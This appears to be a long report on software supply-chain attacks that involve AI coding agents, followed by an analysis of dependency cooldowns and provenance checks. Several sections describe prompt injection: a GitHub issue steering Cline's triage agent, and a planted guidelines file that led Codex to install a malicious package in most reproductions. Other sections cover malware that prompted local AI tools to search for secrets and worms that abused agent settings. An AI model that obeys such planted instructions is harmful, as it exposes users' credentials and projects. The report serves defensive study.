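The attackers used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no harmful code. But they depended on a package from the second layer, listed among many ordinary dependencies, which stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the second-layer packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and then updated the first layer to use it. The first-layer packages could therefore build up a good reputation while the attackers replaced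 the second-layer packages that security companies detected. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found 60 packages with more than 300 versions.

On 28 February 2026 a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) added one of the bait packages to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author, which suggests that the model helped write the change. It doesn't show who chose the package, because the developer may have named it in the request. A January post on Moltbook, a site where agents post about their work, is more suggestive of an agent choosing the package. In it, an agent called Zora wrote that the same package had a function Zora needed to create a cryptocurrency.

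Pezo infers that agents may have been the real targets. The attackers published many packages with descriptions boasting of how well each one did its job, which could persuade a model looking for an exact match. They could also test whether a model would choose a package before publishing it, which is much harder to do with people. Attackers who register the package names that models invent can also test on a model first. In August, Amazon gave a milder warning that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

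Two examples cannot establish Pezo's further claim that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people. Agents that sign their commits and post about their work are also easier to find than developers who do neither.

A person searching npm for the same function could well have chosen the same bait package. ReversingLabs blames the same group for an earlier campaign that tricked human developers with fake job interviews and coding tests. An update bot would not have added the package, but it could have delivered the malware to a project that already used it, because the attackers added the malicious dependency only in version 1.0.2, much as right9ctrl did with event-stream.

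### Cline: an agent that took instructions from strangers

Cline is a coding agent, and one version of it is distributed as an npm package. In February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised release of that package by exploiting another agent, which the maintainers used to sort their mail.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) dates the problem to 21 December 2025, when the maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted new GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Any GitHub user could start the workflow by posting an issue, and Claude could run commands on the build server. A stranger could therefore put instructions for Claude in an issue, and Claude might carry them out.

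The agent's formal permissions let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, its workflow shared temporary storage with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who controlled the agent's workflow could contaminate files that the release workflow would use, and so gain access to the credentials for publishing the package.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January. The maintainers did not act until he made the report public on 9 February. They then removed the workflow within half an hour and began to replace their credentials. But they deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked, although the page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0.

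Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. Its only change was an added install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline reports that the release contained no malicious code and took no user data, and that nobody tampered with the project's source code or its editor extensions. The maintainers compared everything they had published since December with the source code and found no other unauthorised release. The post-mortem doesn't include the number of people who installed version 2.3.0.

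If a person had sorted the issues, a stranger's text could not have run commands on the build server. But attackers can steal credentials this way without an agent. In August 2025, attackers stole the publishing token of Nx, a popular tool for building software, through a workflow that mishandled pull request titles. The workflow involved no language model, and an outsider could run code in it by opening a pull request with a specially written title. BeyondMachines reports that Nx had added the workflow five days before the attack.

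The flaw at Nx was a programming mistake, and programmers can avoid it by treating a title strictly as text. Cline's flaw is harder to avoid, because a model has to interpret an issue to sort it, which exposes the model to any instructions the issue contains. Cline concludes that a model with this kind of access gives every GitHub user the same access. After the incident, it removed the AI sorting and decided that future automation of this kind would not be able to run commands.

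The agent was only one of several causes. If the maintainers had deleted the right token on 9 February, the release of 17 February could not have happened. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not trace each step of the theft. It does credit Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release workflow.

### Nx: malware that used the victim's own AI tools

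The stolen Nx token led to an attack that reached far more people. Nx was downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The malicious versions appeared on 26 August 2025. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025), the Nx team's post-mortem, says the attackers published them for four hours, while Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) says they stayed up for just over five hours.

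Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that a malicious install script checked whether the victim had command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and gave any it found a prompt to search the computer for sensitive files. The malware then uploaded what it had collected to public GitHub repositories. The security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines.

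The attack attracted attention as one of the first known cases of malware using AI tools in this way. But the malware was already running on the machine with the user's own access when it called on an agent. An ordinary program can also search a disk for passwords, as Shai-Hulud did a few weeks later. The AI tools may have made each infection worse by finding files that a fixed list of locations would have missed. They did not help the release reach more machines, except where attackers later used the extra credentials to break in elsewhere.

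### Miasma: files that run when someone opens a project

The Miasma worm appeared in June 2026, a few weeks after Shai-Hulud's source code became public. Hartman (2026) reports in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that Miasma descends from that code, but that analysts could not tell whether TeamPCP or copycats were responsible.

Most of the worm's known spread on npm did not require a coding agent. On 1 June it compromised at least 32 of Red Hat's packages through an employee's GitHub account. Two days later, a variant infected 57 more packages in under two hours. In both waves, the worm ran when anyone installed an infected package.

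Also on 3 June, the worm began to infect source code directly. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found the worm's files in more than 120 repositories, including one of Microsoft's. The worm added them to five repositories belonging to one developer within 49 seconds, using commits that appeared to come from GitHub's own automation. The commit titles described the changes as dependency updates, although they updated no dependencies. Anyone who glanced at a project's history might have taken them for a bot's routine work.

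The worm could run without anyone installing a package, because many development tools read settings from the folder a developer opens, and those settings can include commands to run. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) identifies seven tools that Miasma used in this way across the campaign.

| Tool | Kind of tool | What set off the worm | Did a model have to follow an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
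| Claude Code | Coding agent | Starting a session | No |
| Gemini CLI | Coding agent | Starting a session | No |
| Cursor | Editor with an agent | The agent reading a project rule | Yes |
| VS Code | Editor | Opening the folder | No |
| npm | Package manager | Running the project's tests | No |
| Composer (PHP) and Bundler (Ruby) | Package managers | Using the project's ordinary commands | No |

Cursor's agent was the only one that had to be persuaded to run the worm. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, an ordinary setting ran it at the start of a session, before the model made any decision, so a more cautious model would not have prevented it. Most of these tools ask once whether the user trusts the folder, but SafeDep says developers tend to agree without reading the question.

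A developer with no agent could therefore have run the same code by opening the project in VS Code or testing it. Reading the files in a simple text editor would have been safe. Agents put more people at risk because they make it natural to open an unfamiliar project and ask questions about it. Nobody has published a count of infections that started this way, and SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker gained access to the repositories.

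Attackers expected the method to be useful. On 9 June someone published what they said was the worm's complete toolkit, including ways to target 15 coding agents (Dataminr, 2026). In August the ChainDrop worm also wrote itself into the settings of Claude Code, VS Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on infected machines (*Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов*, 2026).

### Two cases from October 2026

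On 29 October an attacker placed an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace where Cursor users download extensions. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. It sent the attacker details of each machine and tried to set up remote login. Cursor says this setup would have failed on most computers because it needed administrator rights.

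The attacker altered the coding agent's software, and the agent played no part in causing the compromise. Cursor updates extensions automatically unless users turn this off, so some people probably received the bad version without doing anything. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) notes that by 2 November neither Cursor nor Anthropic had explained how the attacker published under Anthropic's verified account. An Anthropic employee said that someone had misused access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's own systems were intact.

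The same thing happened in May to Nx Console, a VS Code extension that has nothing to do with agents. Attackers altered it, and the editor's update system delivered the altered version. Automatic updating explains both cases better than AI does. Hartman reports that a US government advisory on the Nx Console incident also describes the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

A week before the Cursor incident, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Weizman and Samet, described an attack that does depend on an agent. Someone had planted a file of instructions, disguised as engineering guidelines, in a customer's downloads folder. The file told OpenAI's agent, Codex, to install a malicious npm package, but Forever Security's product blocked the installation. When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than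 90% of attempts.

An update bot would have ignored such a file, and a person would have had to read it and choose to follow its instructions. If the installation had succeeded, this would have been the clearest case of an agent installing a malicious package that neither a person nor a bot would have. So far it is a single failed attempt, reported by the company whose product stopped it.

### Which parts of amplification the cases support

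| Case | With a developer instead of the agent | With an update bot instead of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, unmonitored experiment | Infected only by updating the lockfile that day | Probably not infected |
| LiteLLM, FutureSearch | Infected only by starting the plugin that day | Not infected |
| PromptMink | Could easily have chosen the same bait | Infected only if the project already used the bait |
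| Cline | This route closed, though others may have existed | This route closed |
| Nx | Infected, perhaps with fewer files stolen | Infected, perhaps with fewer files stolen |
| Miasma in source code | Infected by using VS Code or running tests | Infected if its pull requests started the tests |
| Claude Code extension | Infected through the editor's updates | Infected through the editor's updates |

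The known cases give little evidence that agents have spread malicious releases to many more projects. An agent or its plugin brought in a malicious package at FutureSearch, at GitGuardian's unnamed company and in the two PromptMink examples. By contrast, GitGuardian found 154 pull requests from bots in the axios attack alone, though this comparison understates the agents' share because bots are much easier to identify.

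Agents are not unusually fast either. Cursor's plugin downloaded LiteLLM six minutes after the upload, and Dependabot was just as quick with axios. An agent matters more when it works on something that no other automation would have touched, like the forgotten experiment.

The evidence on review is stronger. A bot's pull request gives somebody a chance to object. At FutureSearch, the download happened without a pull request, a lockfile change or a question to the engineer. At the unnamed company GitGuardian described, the agent changed a lockfile, but the malware ran as part of the update and nobody was monitoring the project. Nobody in either case had a practical opportunity to refuse the new version before it ran.

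Agents seem to make the most difference in what an attacker can access. The laptop at FutureSearch held server login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, all of which FutureSearch had to assume the attacker now had. The same malware could have stolen much less in the restricted test runs that GitHub gives Dependabot's pull requests. Cline's agent had few permissions of its own, but it could run commands too close to the publishing credentials. A developer who installs packages by hand on the same laptop exposes the same keys, so the agent adds to the danger mainly by installing more often and with less supervision.

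### Why the public cases are a poor sample

Both LiteLLM infections were discovered because the machines became overloaded. At FutureSearch, the attacker's programming mistake caused the overload. The unnamed company described by GitGuardian also noticed an unusual load, possibly for the same reason, after its monitoring had detected nothing. If the malware had worked as intended, both companies might have missed it, and there would be no public example of an agent or its plugin installing LiteLLM that day. Other agents may have installed less noticeable malware that nobody has connected to them.

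Publicity probably has the opposite effect, making the part agents played look larger than it was. Security companies wrote most of these reports, and malware that involves Claude or Codex gets more attention than another stolen password. An infection in which a developer typed the install command is unlikely to get its own article.

Even with a complete list of infections caused by agents, researchers could not tell whether agents' installs are riskier than people's without knowing how many installs agents make. If agents make 30% of all installs and cause 30% of infections, their installs are, on average, no more dangerous than people's. Agents could still increase the total number of infections by installing packages that nobody would otherwise have installed. To measure that increase, researchers would have to compare similar teams with and without agents during the same attack.

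Most of the records needed for such a comparison don't exist. When an agent runs an install command in a developer's terminal, the registry receives the same kind of request as when the developer types the command. At FutureSearch, Cursor happened to keep a log of the download, and in the PromptMink case the commit happened to name Claude. GitGuardian could count Dependabot's changes to axios only because Dependabot uses its own account.

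## How long an update should wait

A cooldown makes a project wait a set time before adopting each new version of a package, in the hope that somebody will discover a malicious release first. A one-day cooldown would have prevented both LiteLLM infections, because PyPI removed the malicious versions on the day they appeared.

Nearly all releases are good, and the rule delays those too. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company server that sits between the staff and the registries and blocks npm and PyPI releases less than seven days old. In its first twelve days, it blocked 71 downloads. The ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of common programming tools, such as vite and rollup.

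### Where the wait applies

Update bots and package managers apply a cooldown at different points. Dependabot waits before it opens a pull request. Since 14 July 2026, it has waited three days by default for every kind of package it supports, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), and owners can change the period or turn it off. According to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* (2026), Renovate prepares the update on a separate branch and marks it "pending" until the version is old enough. Auto-merge waits too, but if the project runs tests on that branch, the new code could run before the cooldown ends.

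A package manager applies the wait when it chooses versions, so the rule also covers installs by developers and agents. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) describes how Bundler, the package manager for Ruby, does this. Bundler gets each version's publication time from the registry and skips versions that are too new in favour of older ones. pnpm works similarly and also treats the newest version that is old enough as the "latest" one.

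The rule depends on accurate dates. Bundler accepts versions with no publication time, while Renovate has held them back since version 42. On PyPI, one release can contain several files, so an attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), although nobody has confirmed such an attack there.

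| Tool | Default wait in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dependabot, routine updates | Three days |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day, with an exception for lack of older matches |
| npm 12 | None, though users can set one |
| uv (Python) | None, though users can set one |
| Bundler (Ruby) | None, though users can set one |
| Cargo (Rust) | None, though users can set one from Rust 1.100 |

npm has offered a waiting rule since February 2026 and uv has accepted periods such as "one week" since December 2025, according to Willison (2026). Neither turns it on by default. The new defaults that GitHub announced for npm 12 concern install scripts and packages from outside the registry. Someone proposed a three-day default for uv, but CodSpeed, a service that tests how code changes affect a program's speed, lists the proposal as closed. Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*,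 reported in October that Cargo's version would also be optional.

pnpm's default is weaker than it looks. Santos-Grueiro calls it "loose" because pnpm installs a newer release anyway if no older version meets the request. If a user sets the period explicitly, recent versions of pnpm apply it strictly. They refuse anything younger and also check the versions already in the lockfile. Without that check, a project that recorded a malicious version during an attack could keep installing it.

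Even a careful user can get the setting wrong. In *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, mcollina shows that npm counts the wait in days and pnpm counts it in minutes. A developer who copies the number 7 from npm to pnpm gets a wait of seven minutes instead of seven days.

### What a wait would have stopped

In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff reviewed ten supply chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. The exception was presumably XZ, which was in the sample and took about five weeks to discover. Woodruff's post calls the sample very small, and insanitybit's *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) quotes his figures to dispute them. GitHub later based its three-day default on a review of 21 widely reported incidents. It concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived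 releases, but it doesn't give a count for each waiting time.

Santos-Grueiro does, for the 41 malicious releases in the study's 12 reconstructed incidents (ten on npm and two on PyPI). The study also measured how soon security notices followed the release of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages.

| Strict wait | Reconstructed releases kept out | Incidents avoided entirely | Wider npm count: notice published in time |
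|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 of 41 (88%) | 10 of 12 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 11 of 12 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 of 41 (98%) | 11 of 12 | 90% |

Waiting a week would certainly have kept out all but one of the 41 releases, and might have kept out that one too, since its removal time is unknown. For 20 of the others, the study has only the latest possible removal time, and some were probably removed sooner.

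However, the selection of incidents favours waiting. An attack qualified only if a security notice or post-mortem listed the malicious versions and attributed them to stolen credentials or publishing tokens. That excludes event-stream and XZ, where the attacker had earned or received the right to publish. It also excludes attacks through a project's own release process, like the one on TanStack. Santos-Grueiro included only one or two packages from worms that infected hundreds. The 88% and 98% therefore apply only to attacks that used stolen credentials or tokens.

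The wider npm count includes attacks regardless of how the attacker got in, and its results are less favourable. The npm registry often removes a release before the notice appears, so waiting probably works somewhat better than the last column suggests. But the count includes only discovered attacks, and many of the versions come from a few large worms. In both sets of figures, the first day of waiting achieves far more than the next six.

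GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems. That seems right for backdoors but too pessimistic for the other two, since a project that waited a week would have avoided both the sabotaged version of colors and the TanStack releases. How well a cooldown works depends more on how quickly people notice the harm than on how the attacker gained the ability to publish.

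The benefit of a cooldown also depends on how often a project would otherwise install new versions, so it matters most for the projects with the most automation. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) cites the company's February 2026 report that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### Who already waits

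Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot between July 2025, when its cooldown setting became available, and the end of April 2026. Only 135 (9%) adopted the setting, and Dependabot had no default wait at the time. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026, and some late adopters may have been reacting to the axios attack on 31 March.

A project can set a different wait for each kind of package it uses. Of 244 such settings, 157 (64%) were seven days; the shortest was two days and the longest 42. Tanaka and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that seven days is the best choice. Some projects may have chosen it because of a linter, a program that checks files for mistakes. Of the 75 projects for which the researchers found a purely security-related reason, 43 were responding to a linter's warning. The linter that the study names, zizmor, warns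 by default about any wait shorter than seven days.

Projects that adopted a cooldown kept it, except for three that removed it temporarily while they investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests. All three restored it. Projects raised six settings from three or four days to seven and lowered none. This suggests that the delay caused little trouble, although many of the projects had used it for only a few months. Early adopters also tend to have more contributors and a published security policy, and they may handle urgent fixes better than most projects.

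### Relying on other people to be attacked first

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that a cooldown works only because other people don't have one. They install the new release, get attacked and report it, which warns the people who waited. "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first," Paterson writes. If everyone waited a week, attacks might just be discovered a week later.

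Paterson is partly right, especially about malware that scanners don't recognise. The usual reply is that security companies such as StepSecurity and Elastic inspect new releases without waiting for victims, so a universal cooldown wouldn't affect their work. But the first public warning about LiteLLM came from FutureSearch, after a laptop there crashed. If FutureSearch had waited a week to install the release, it would not have given that warning, and nobody knows how long a scanner would have taken to find the malware.

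Paterson proposes moving the wait to the registry. npm and PyPI normally make a release available to everyone as soon as a maintainer publishes it. Instead, the release would first spend some days in an upload queue, where scanners could examine it, anyone could compare it with the previous version, and volunteers could choose to try it. The registry would also notify all the package's maintainers, who might spot a release that none of them had made. Debian already works somewhat like this. A new package normally waits two to ten days before it enters the "testing" version of the system, and a security team can speed up urgent fixes.

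A queue would also protect people who forget to configure a cooldown or accidentally bypass it. For example, a developer who installs LiteLLM outside a project does not get the project's setting. The editor plugin at FutureSearch bypassed the project's version limit in the same way. Jurković's server solves this problem for one company, because every download passes through it, whichever program makes the request.

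A queue would delay every urgent fix for everyone unless the registry made an exception, and somebody would have to judge those exceptions quickly and correctly for millions of packages. Paterson suggests that companies in a hurry could pay for a faster review, which would also help fund the work. But volunteers who maintain free packages would still need someone to review their urgent fixes.

npm has adopted a small part of the idea with staged publishing, which holds a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) describes. But it has no minimum wait, so once a maintainer approves a release, outsiders get no extra time to examine it before others install it.

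### Attackers who wait too

insanitybit argues that the figures from past attacks prove little, because those attackers expected their victims to update quickly. If most projects waited a week, an attacker could write code that did nothing for eight days. Datadog agrees that patient attackers may do this, and adds that code which doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover.

However, a thief who waits risks being caught. The malicious code is public for the whole week, and scanners can read it even if it hasn't run. The real maintainer may also notice an unfamiliar release and ask the registry to remove it. An attacker can reduce the risk from scanners by publishing a harmless version and adding the harmful part later. If the harmful part arrives in a new release, as it did with event-stream, the cooldown starts again for that release. If the program downloads it directly from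 the attacker's server, no package manager checks its age.

There is little sign so far that attackers have changed their methods. ChainDrop came three weeks after Dependabot's new default and still began to spread within minutes. But most projects could still install new npm releases immediately, so its attackers had no need to delay. A long wait may push the most capable attackers towards slower methods while still stopping those who only know how to attack quickly. insanitybit is right that nobody can tell from past attacks how large each group would be.

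Some attacks avoid the waiting period because they don't release a new version. In the trivy-action attack, the attackers pointed existing version labels to malicious code. Schneider therefore recommends pinning dependencies to commit hashes and adding a cooldown, which delays any bot that updates the hash.

### Fixes that arrive late

The blog post *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* makes the most detailed case against waiting. In its opening example, a researcher publishes a flaw in a Python package, and the maintainers release a fix the same day. A project's package manager ignores the fix because it is too new. The project stays on the vulnerable version, so its audit tool, which checks for known flaws, fails every build until the wait ends or somebody grants an exemption.

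The post then estimates the costs for a typical company. It assumes that 25 flaws a year affect the company's dependencies and that it would otherwise fix each one in a day. It also assumes that one malicious release every ten years appears in a package the company might install. If F is the cost of running one known flaw for one day, and A is the cost of one successful attack, then:

- with no cooldown, the yearly cost is 25F + 0.1 × 0.341 × A
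- with an eight-day cooldown, it is 200F + 0.1 × 0.196 × A

The decimals 0.341 and 0.196 are the chances that the company installs a malicious release before anyone discovers it, assuming the company normally updates within a week. The eight-day wait adds 175F and removes 0.0145A, so it is worthwhile only if one attack does at least as much harm as about 12,000 days with a known flaw. The post concludes that most companies should not wait that long. Under these assumptions, a one-day cooldown adds no exposure to known flaws, because the company already takes a day to respond.

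The post describes its inputs as guesses, and some of them strongly favour its conclusion. A project with a bot that installs every release at once would certainly install the malicious one, so the first decimal rises to 1 and the threshold falls to about 2,200. One malicious release in ten years also looks too low for JavaScript. A project that used both axios and ESLint could have encountered two malicious releases between March and August 2026. At one malicious release a year, the original threshold of 12,000 falls to about 1,200.

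The risk of delaying a security fix also depends on how quickly a team would otherwise install it. The median company in Verizon's figures took 43 days to fix a critical flaw. If the fix would spend those days in a queue anyway, a week's cooldown can run at the same time and add no delay. The extra risk falls mainly on teams that patch within days, especially those with programs that attackers can reach from the internet.

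As an alternative, the post recommends installing new releases at once and running them on a test copy of the service before customers get them. This is a good way to find ordinary bugs, but the malicious axios release ran during installation, so it would have infected a test machine before any test began.

### Letting security fixes through

Letting security fixes skip the wait removes most of the downside in that calculation. Dependabot does this by default for flaws with a published notice, but GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that owners must first turn on security updates, along with the alerts and dependency list those updates rely on. According to Schneider, security updates in Renovate can stay pending if the owners wrote a broad waiting rule and forgot to exclude them. A package manager may also have its own cooldown that blocks the fix at the next step. npm now warns users when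 this happens and lets them exempt named packages.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* predicts that teams will exempt a package from the wait each time it needs an urgent fix and never remove the exemption, so that after a year the rule no longer covers the packages that matter most. Tanaka and colleagues found only five settings with a list of exemptions, so exemptions were not yet common. Dependabot users have less need for them because security fixes skip the wait.

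A more serious risk is that an attacker might exploit the exception. As insanitybit points out, someone who controls a package could publish a malicious release, then announce a flaw in the previous version. A tool that relied on the announcement would skip the cooldown for the malicious release. No such trick appears in the accounts of axios, ChainDrop and the other thefts, though it would become more attractive as more projects adopted cooldowns. The defence is to have someone independent check the notice before bots act on it, but this could delay an urgent fix.

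Schneider suggests requiring somebody to justify each urgent update. The security team assesses critical flaws within 24 hours and installs the fixes within 72. It records every time it skips the cooldown, examines what changed in the package, and checks the release again once the normal wait would have ended. This suits a company with a security team, but the two maintainers of the booking website would probably have to rely on the automatic exception.

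### One fix and one attack

Suppose the booking website has a bot that checks for new versions at half past every hour, merges them automatically and publishes the site at once. On Monday at 09:00, the maintainers of the dates package announce a serious flaw and release the fix, version 5.6.1. Attackers have a working exploit nine hours later, as in Cohen's case. On Thursday at 09:00, a thief publishes a malicious version, 5.7.0, and npm removes it after 3.1 hours.

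| Rule | Site gets the fix | Time open to the exploit | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Monday, 09:30 | None | Installed on Thursday at 09:30 |
| One day | Tuesday, 09:30 | 15.5 hours | Avoided |
| Seven days | The next Monday, 09:30 | 6 days 15.5 hours | Avoided |
| Seven days, except security fixes | Monday, 09:30 | None | Avoided |

The last rule does best here because only the maintainers published a notice. If they had fixed the flaw without a notice, the bot would have treated 5.6.1 as a routine update, and the last row would match the one above it. If the thief had published a false notice about 5.6.1 and the bot had believed it, the site would have installed the malicious release on Thursday morning, as it would have with no wait.

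The one-day rule does reasonably well in both cases. It delays a fix that has no notice by at most a day, and it works nearly as well as a week against most thefts. It is weaker against slower thefts. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a one-day wouldn't have been long enough for four releases of eslint-config-prettier and one of @rspack/core. A site that holds customers' money might accept later fixes to guard against slower thefts. A site that only displays opening hours has less reason to, and might reasonably choose one to three days.

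None of the rules would have stopped a slow infiltration like the one at event-stream.

### Agents and the newest release

A cooldown conflicts with advice to use the newest release. YUL, for example, blocks an agent from writing an older version. Suppose 5.7.0 is a genuine release that is three days old. If the agent pins 5.6.1, YUL rejects it as stale. If the agent pins 5.7.0, a package manager with a strict seven-day cooldown refuses to install it. The agent can't satisfy both rules until 5.7.0 is a week old.

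A version range avoids the problem. YUL accepts ^5.6.1 because the range includes 5.7.0, and a package manager like pnpm then picks 5.6.1, the newest version that is old enough. A range doesn't work for GitHub Actions, where YUL requires the commit hash of the latest release.

pnpm's loose default has the opposite effect. If an agent looks up the newest release and asks for exactly that version, no older version can match, so pnpm installs it however new it is, even if it is malicious. An exact version number, normally the cautious choice, cancels the wait in this case. Dependabot's three days would not have helped either, because they apply only to Dependabot's own pull requests. An agent that runs npm 12 with its default settings has no cooldown at all.

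The two kinds of advice are easier to reconcile than these cases suggest. YUL mostly addresses dependencies that are months or years out of date, so an agent that always chose the newest release at least a week old would avoid nearly all of that staleness. It would still miss any fix published in the past week, so the tool it uses to pick versions would also have to check for security notices.

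## Can checks on a release tell a malicious one from a genuine one?

A cooldown gives people time to notice that a release is malicious, but the person reviewing the update is unlikely to notice, because the pull request doesn't show the package's new code. To see what changed between versions 5.6.0 and 5.7.0 of the dates package, the booking site's maintainers would have to download both and compare them.

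Passing tests is weak evidence that a release is genuine, since most attackers want the application to keep working. Tests would probably have caught the sabotaged version of colors, but not the malicious axios releases.

More useful checks look at how a release reached the registry or at the code inside it. Programs can check publication records quickly, but attackers can sometimes produce the same records for a malicious release. Reading the code is a more direct way to tell whether a release is malicious, though it misses some malicious releases and flags some genuine ones.

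### How trusted publishing and provenance work

Suppose the maintainers of the dates package keep its code on GitHub and used to publish it with a long-lived token, which a thief could copy and use from anywhere. With trusted publishing, they no longer need the token:

1. The maintainers tell npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When they make a release, the workflow runs on a GitHub server, and GitHub gives it a signed statement of which repository and workflow it is.
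3. npm compares this statement with what the maintainers registered. If the two match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
4. A signing service checks the same statement and issues a short-lived certificate that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. It records the certificate in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The last step creates the provenance. According to npm, trusted publishing adds it automatically when a public package comes from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, but not when the project uses the build service CircleCI.

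Anyone can then verify that version 5.7.0 came from the project's repository through the named workflow. But npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. If an attacker gets malicious code into the workflow, the provenance will still correctly record that the release came from that workflow.

Many packages have no provenance to check. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of those chosen at random.

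### When a release has weaker evidence than earlier ones

An attacker who uploads a release with stolen credentials bypasses the project's workflow, so the release may lack the provenance that earlier ones had. GitHub says the community treats it as a warning sign when a package stops using trusted publishing.

In November 2025 pnpm made this an automatic rule that is off by default. The rule ranks trusted publishing above provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence. If a new version ranks below the best earlier release of the same package, pnpm blocks the installation. In October, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a firewall that can apply a similar check to packages that coding agents request.

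Unlike a cooldown, such a rule can stop a malicious release before anyone has discovered that it is malicious. Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's rule on the 41 malicious releases from the reconstructed thefts, on the npm malware in the wider count and on nearly 2,000 ordinary packages.

| What Santos-Grueiro measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Malicious releases that the rule flags, in the reconstructed thefts | 17 of 41 |
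| Thefts in which it flags at least one release | 5 of 12 |
| Attacked npm packages that had earlier evidence to compare | 289 of 1,654 (17.5%) |
| Malicious npm versions that it flags | At most 507 of 4,229 (12.0%) |
| Popular packages that it stops from installing | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |
| Recently updated packages that it stops from installing | 76 of 997 (7.6%) |

The rule misses so many attacks mainly because most of the packages had never published any evidence, so a release without it looked normal. The 17.5% figure is uncertain because about half of the packages with earlier evidence come from two waves of attacks. Allowing for this, Santos-Grueiro puts the plausible range at 6.5% to 43.9%.

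The rule should catch more of these thefts as more projects adopt provenance. Thirteen of the 41 releases came out before npm offered provenance. Of the other 28, the rule flags 17, or about 61%.

### A security fix that looks like a takeover

pnpm refused to install 16 popular packages, 14 of them because they depend on one genuine release, semver 6.3.1. semver is a package for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7.5.2 and published the fix with provenance. In July one of them made the same fix for people still using the 6.x series and published it by hand, without provenance, as 6.3.1. pnpm compares 6.3.1 with everything published before it, finds weaker evidence, and blocks the fix as a "possible package takeover".

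Users asked pnpm to compare each release only with others in the same major version. That would let through semver 6.3.1, but also axios 0.30.4, one of the two malicious axios versions, because the previous release in that series, 0.30.3, also lacked provenance. The maintainers had published 0.30.3 from the same account. The only difference Santos-Grueiro found between the two releases' publication records was the account's email address, which the attacker had changed but could have left as it was.

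Many users deal with false alarms by making exceptions. Of the 4,516 public repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 exempt semver 6.3.1. This is fairly safe because it allows only one known release. But 290 repositories exempt whole packages, and a project that exempts all of axios to install 0.30.3 would also allow the attacker's 0.30.4.

Maintainers can avoid the problem by publishing every fix through the usual workflow. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, a package that generates unique identifiers, fixed a flaw in three older release series. They published one fix by hand and the other two through trusted publishing a few minutes later, and pnpm blocked only the first. Five days later they published the blocked fix again through trusted publishing, and pnpm accepted it.

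### What an attacker can also show

The more serious weakness is that an attacker may be able to supply the evidence the rule requires. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence with the access they already had. They had little reason to try because few projects used the rule, so its results on past attacks probably overstate how well it would work against attackers who expected it.

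Checking the publisher's identity does not reliably distinguish malicious releases from genuine ones. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account publishes under the maintainer's name, so a check for unfamiliar publishers missed all 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher Santos-Grueiro could identify. A check for any change in the signing certificate flags 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases, largely because the certificate names the branch or tag, which often changes between releases.

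pnpm's rule may still complement a cooldown. A strict one-day wait keeps out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and the rule flags the other five, so together they would have stopped all 41. But those five come from the two thefts for which Santos-Grueiro had to infer that provenance was missing, so this result is tentative.

Maintainers can also set npm to reject any upload made with a token. In the same sample, this setting would have stopped the 20 releases published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 from attackers who controlled the whole account.

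### Malicious releases with valid provenance

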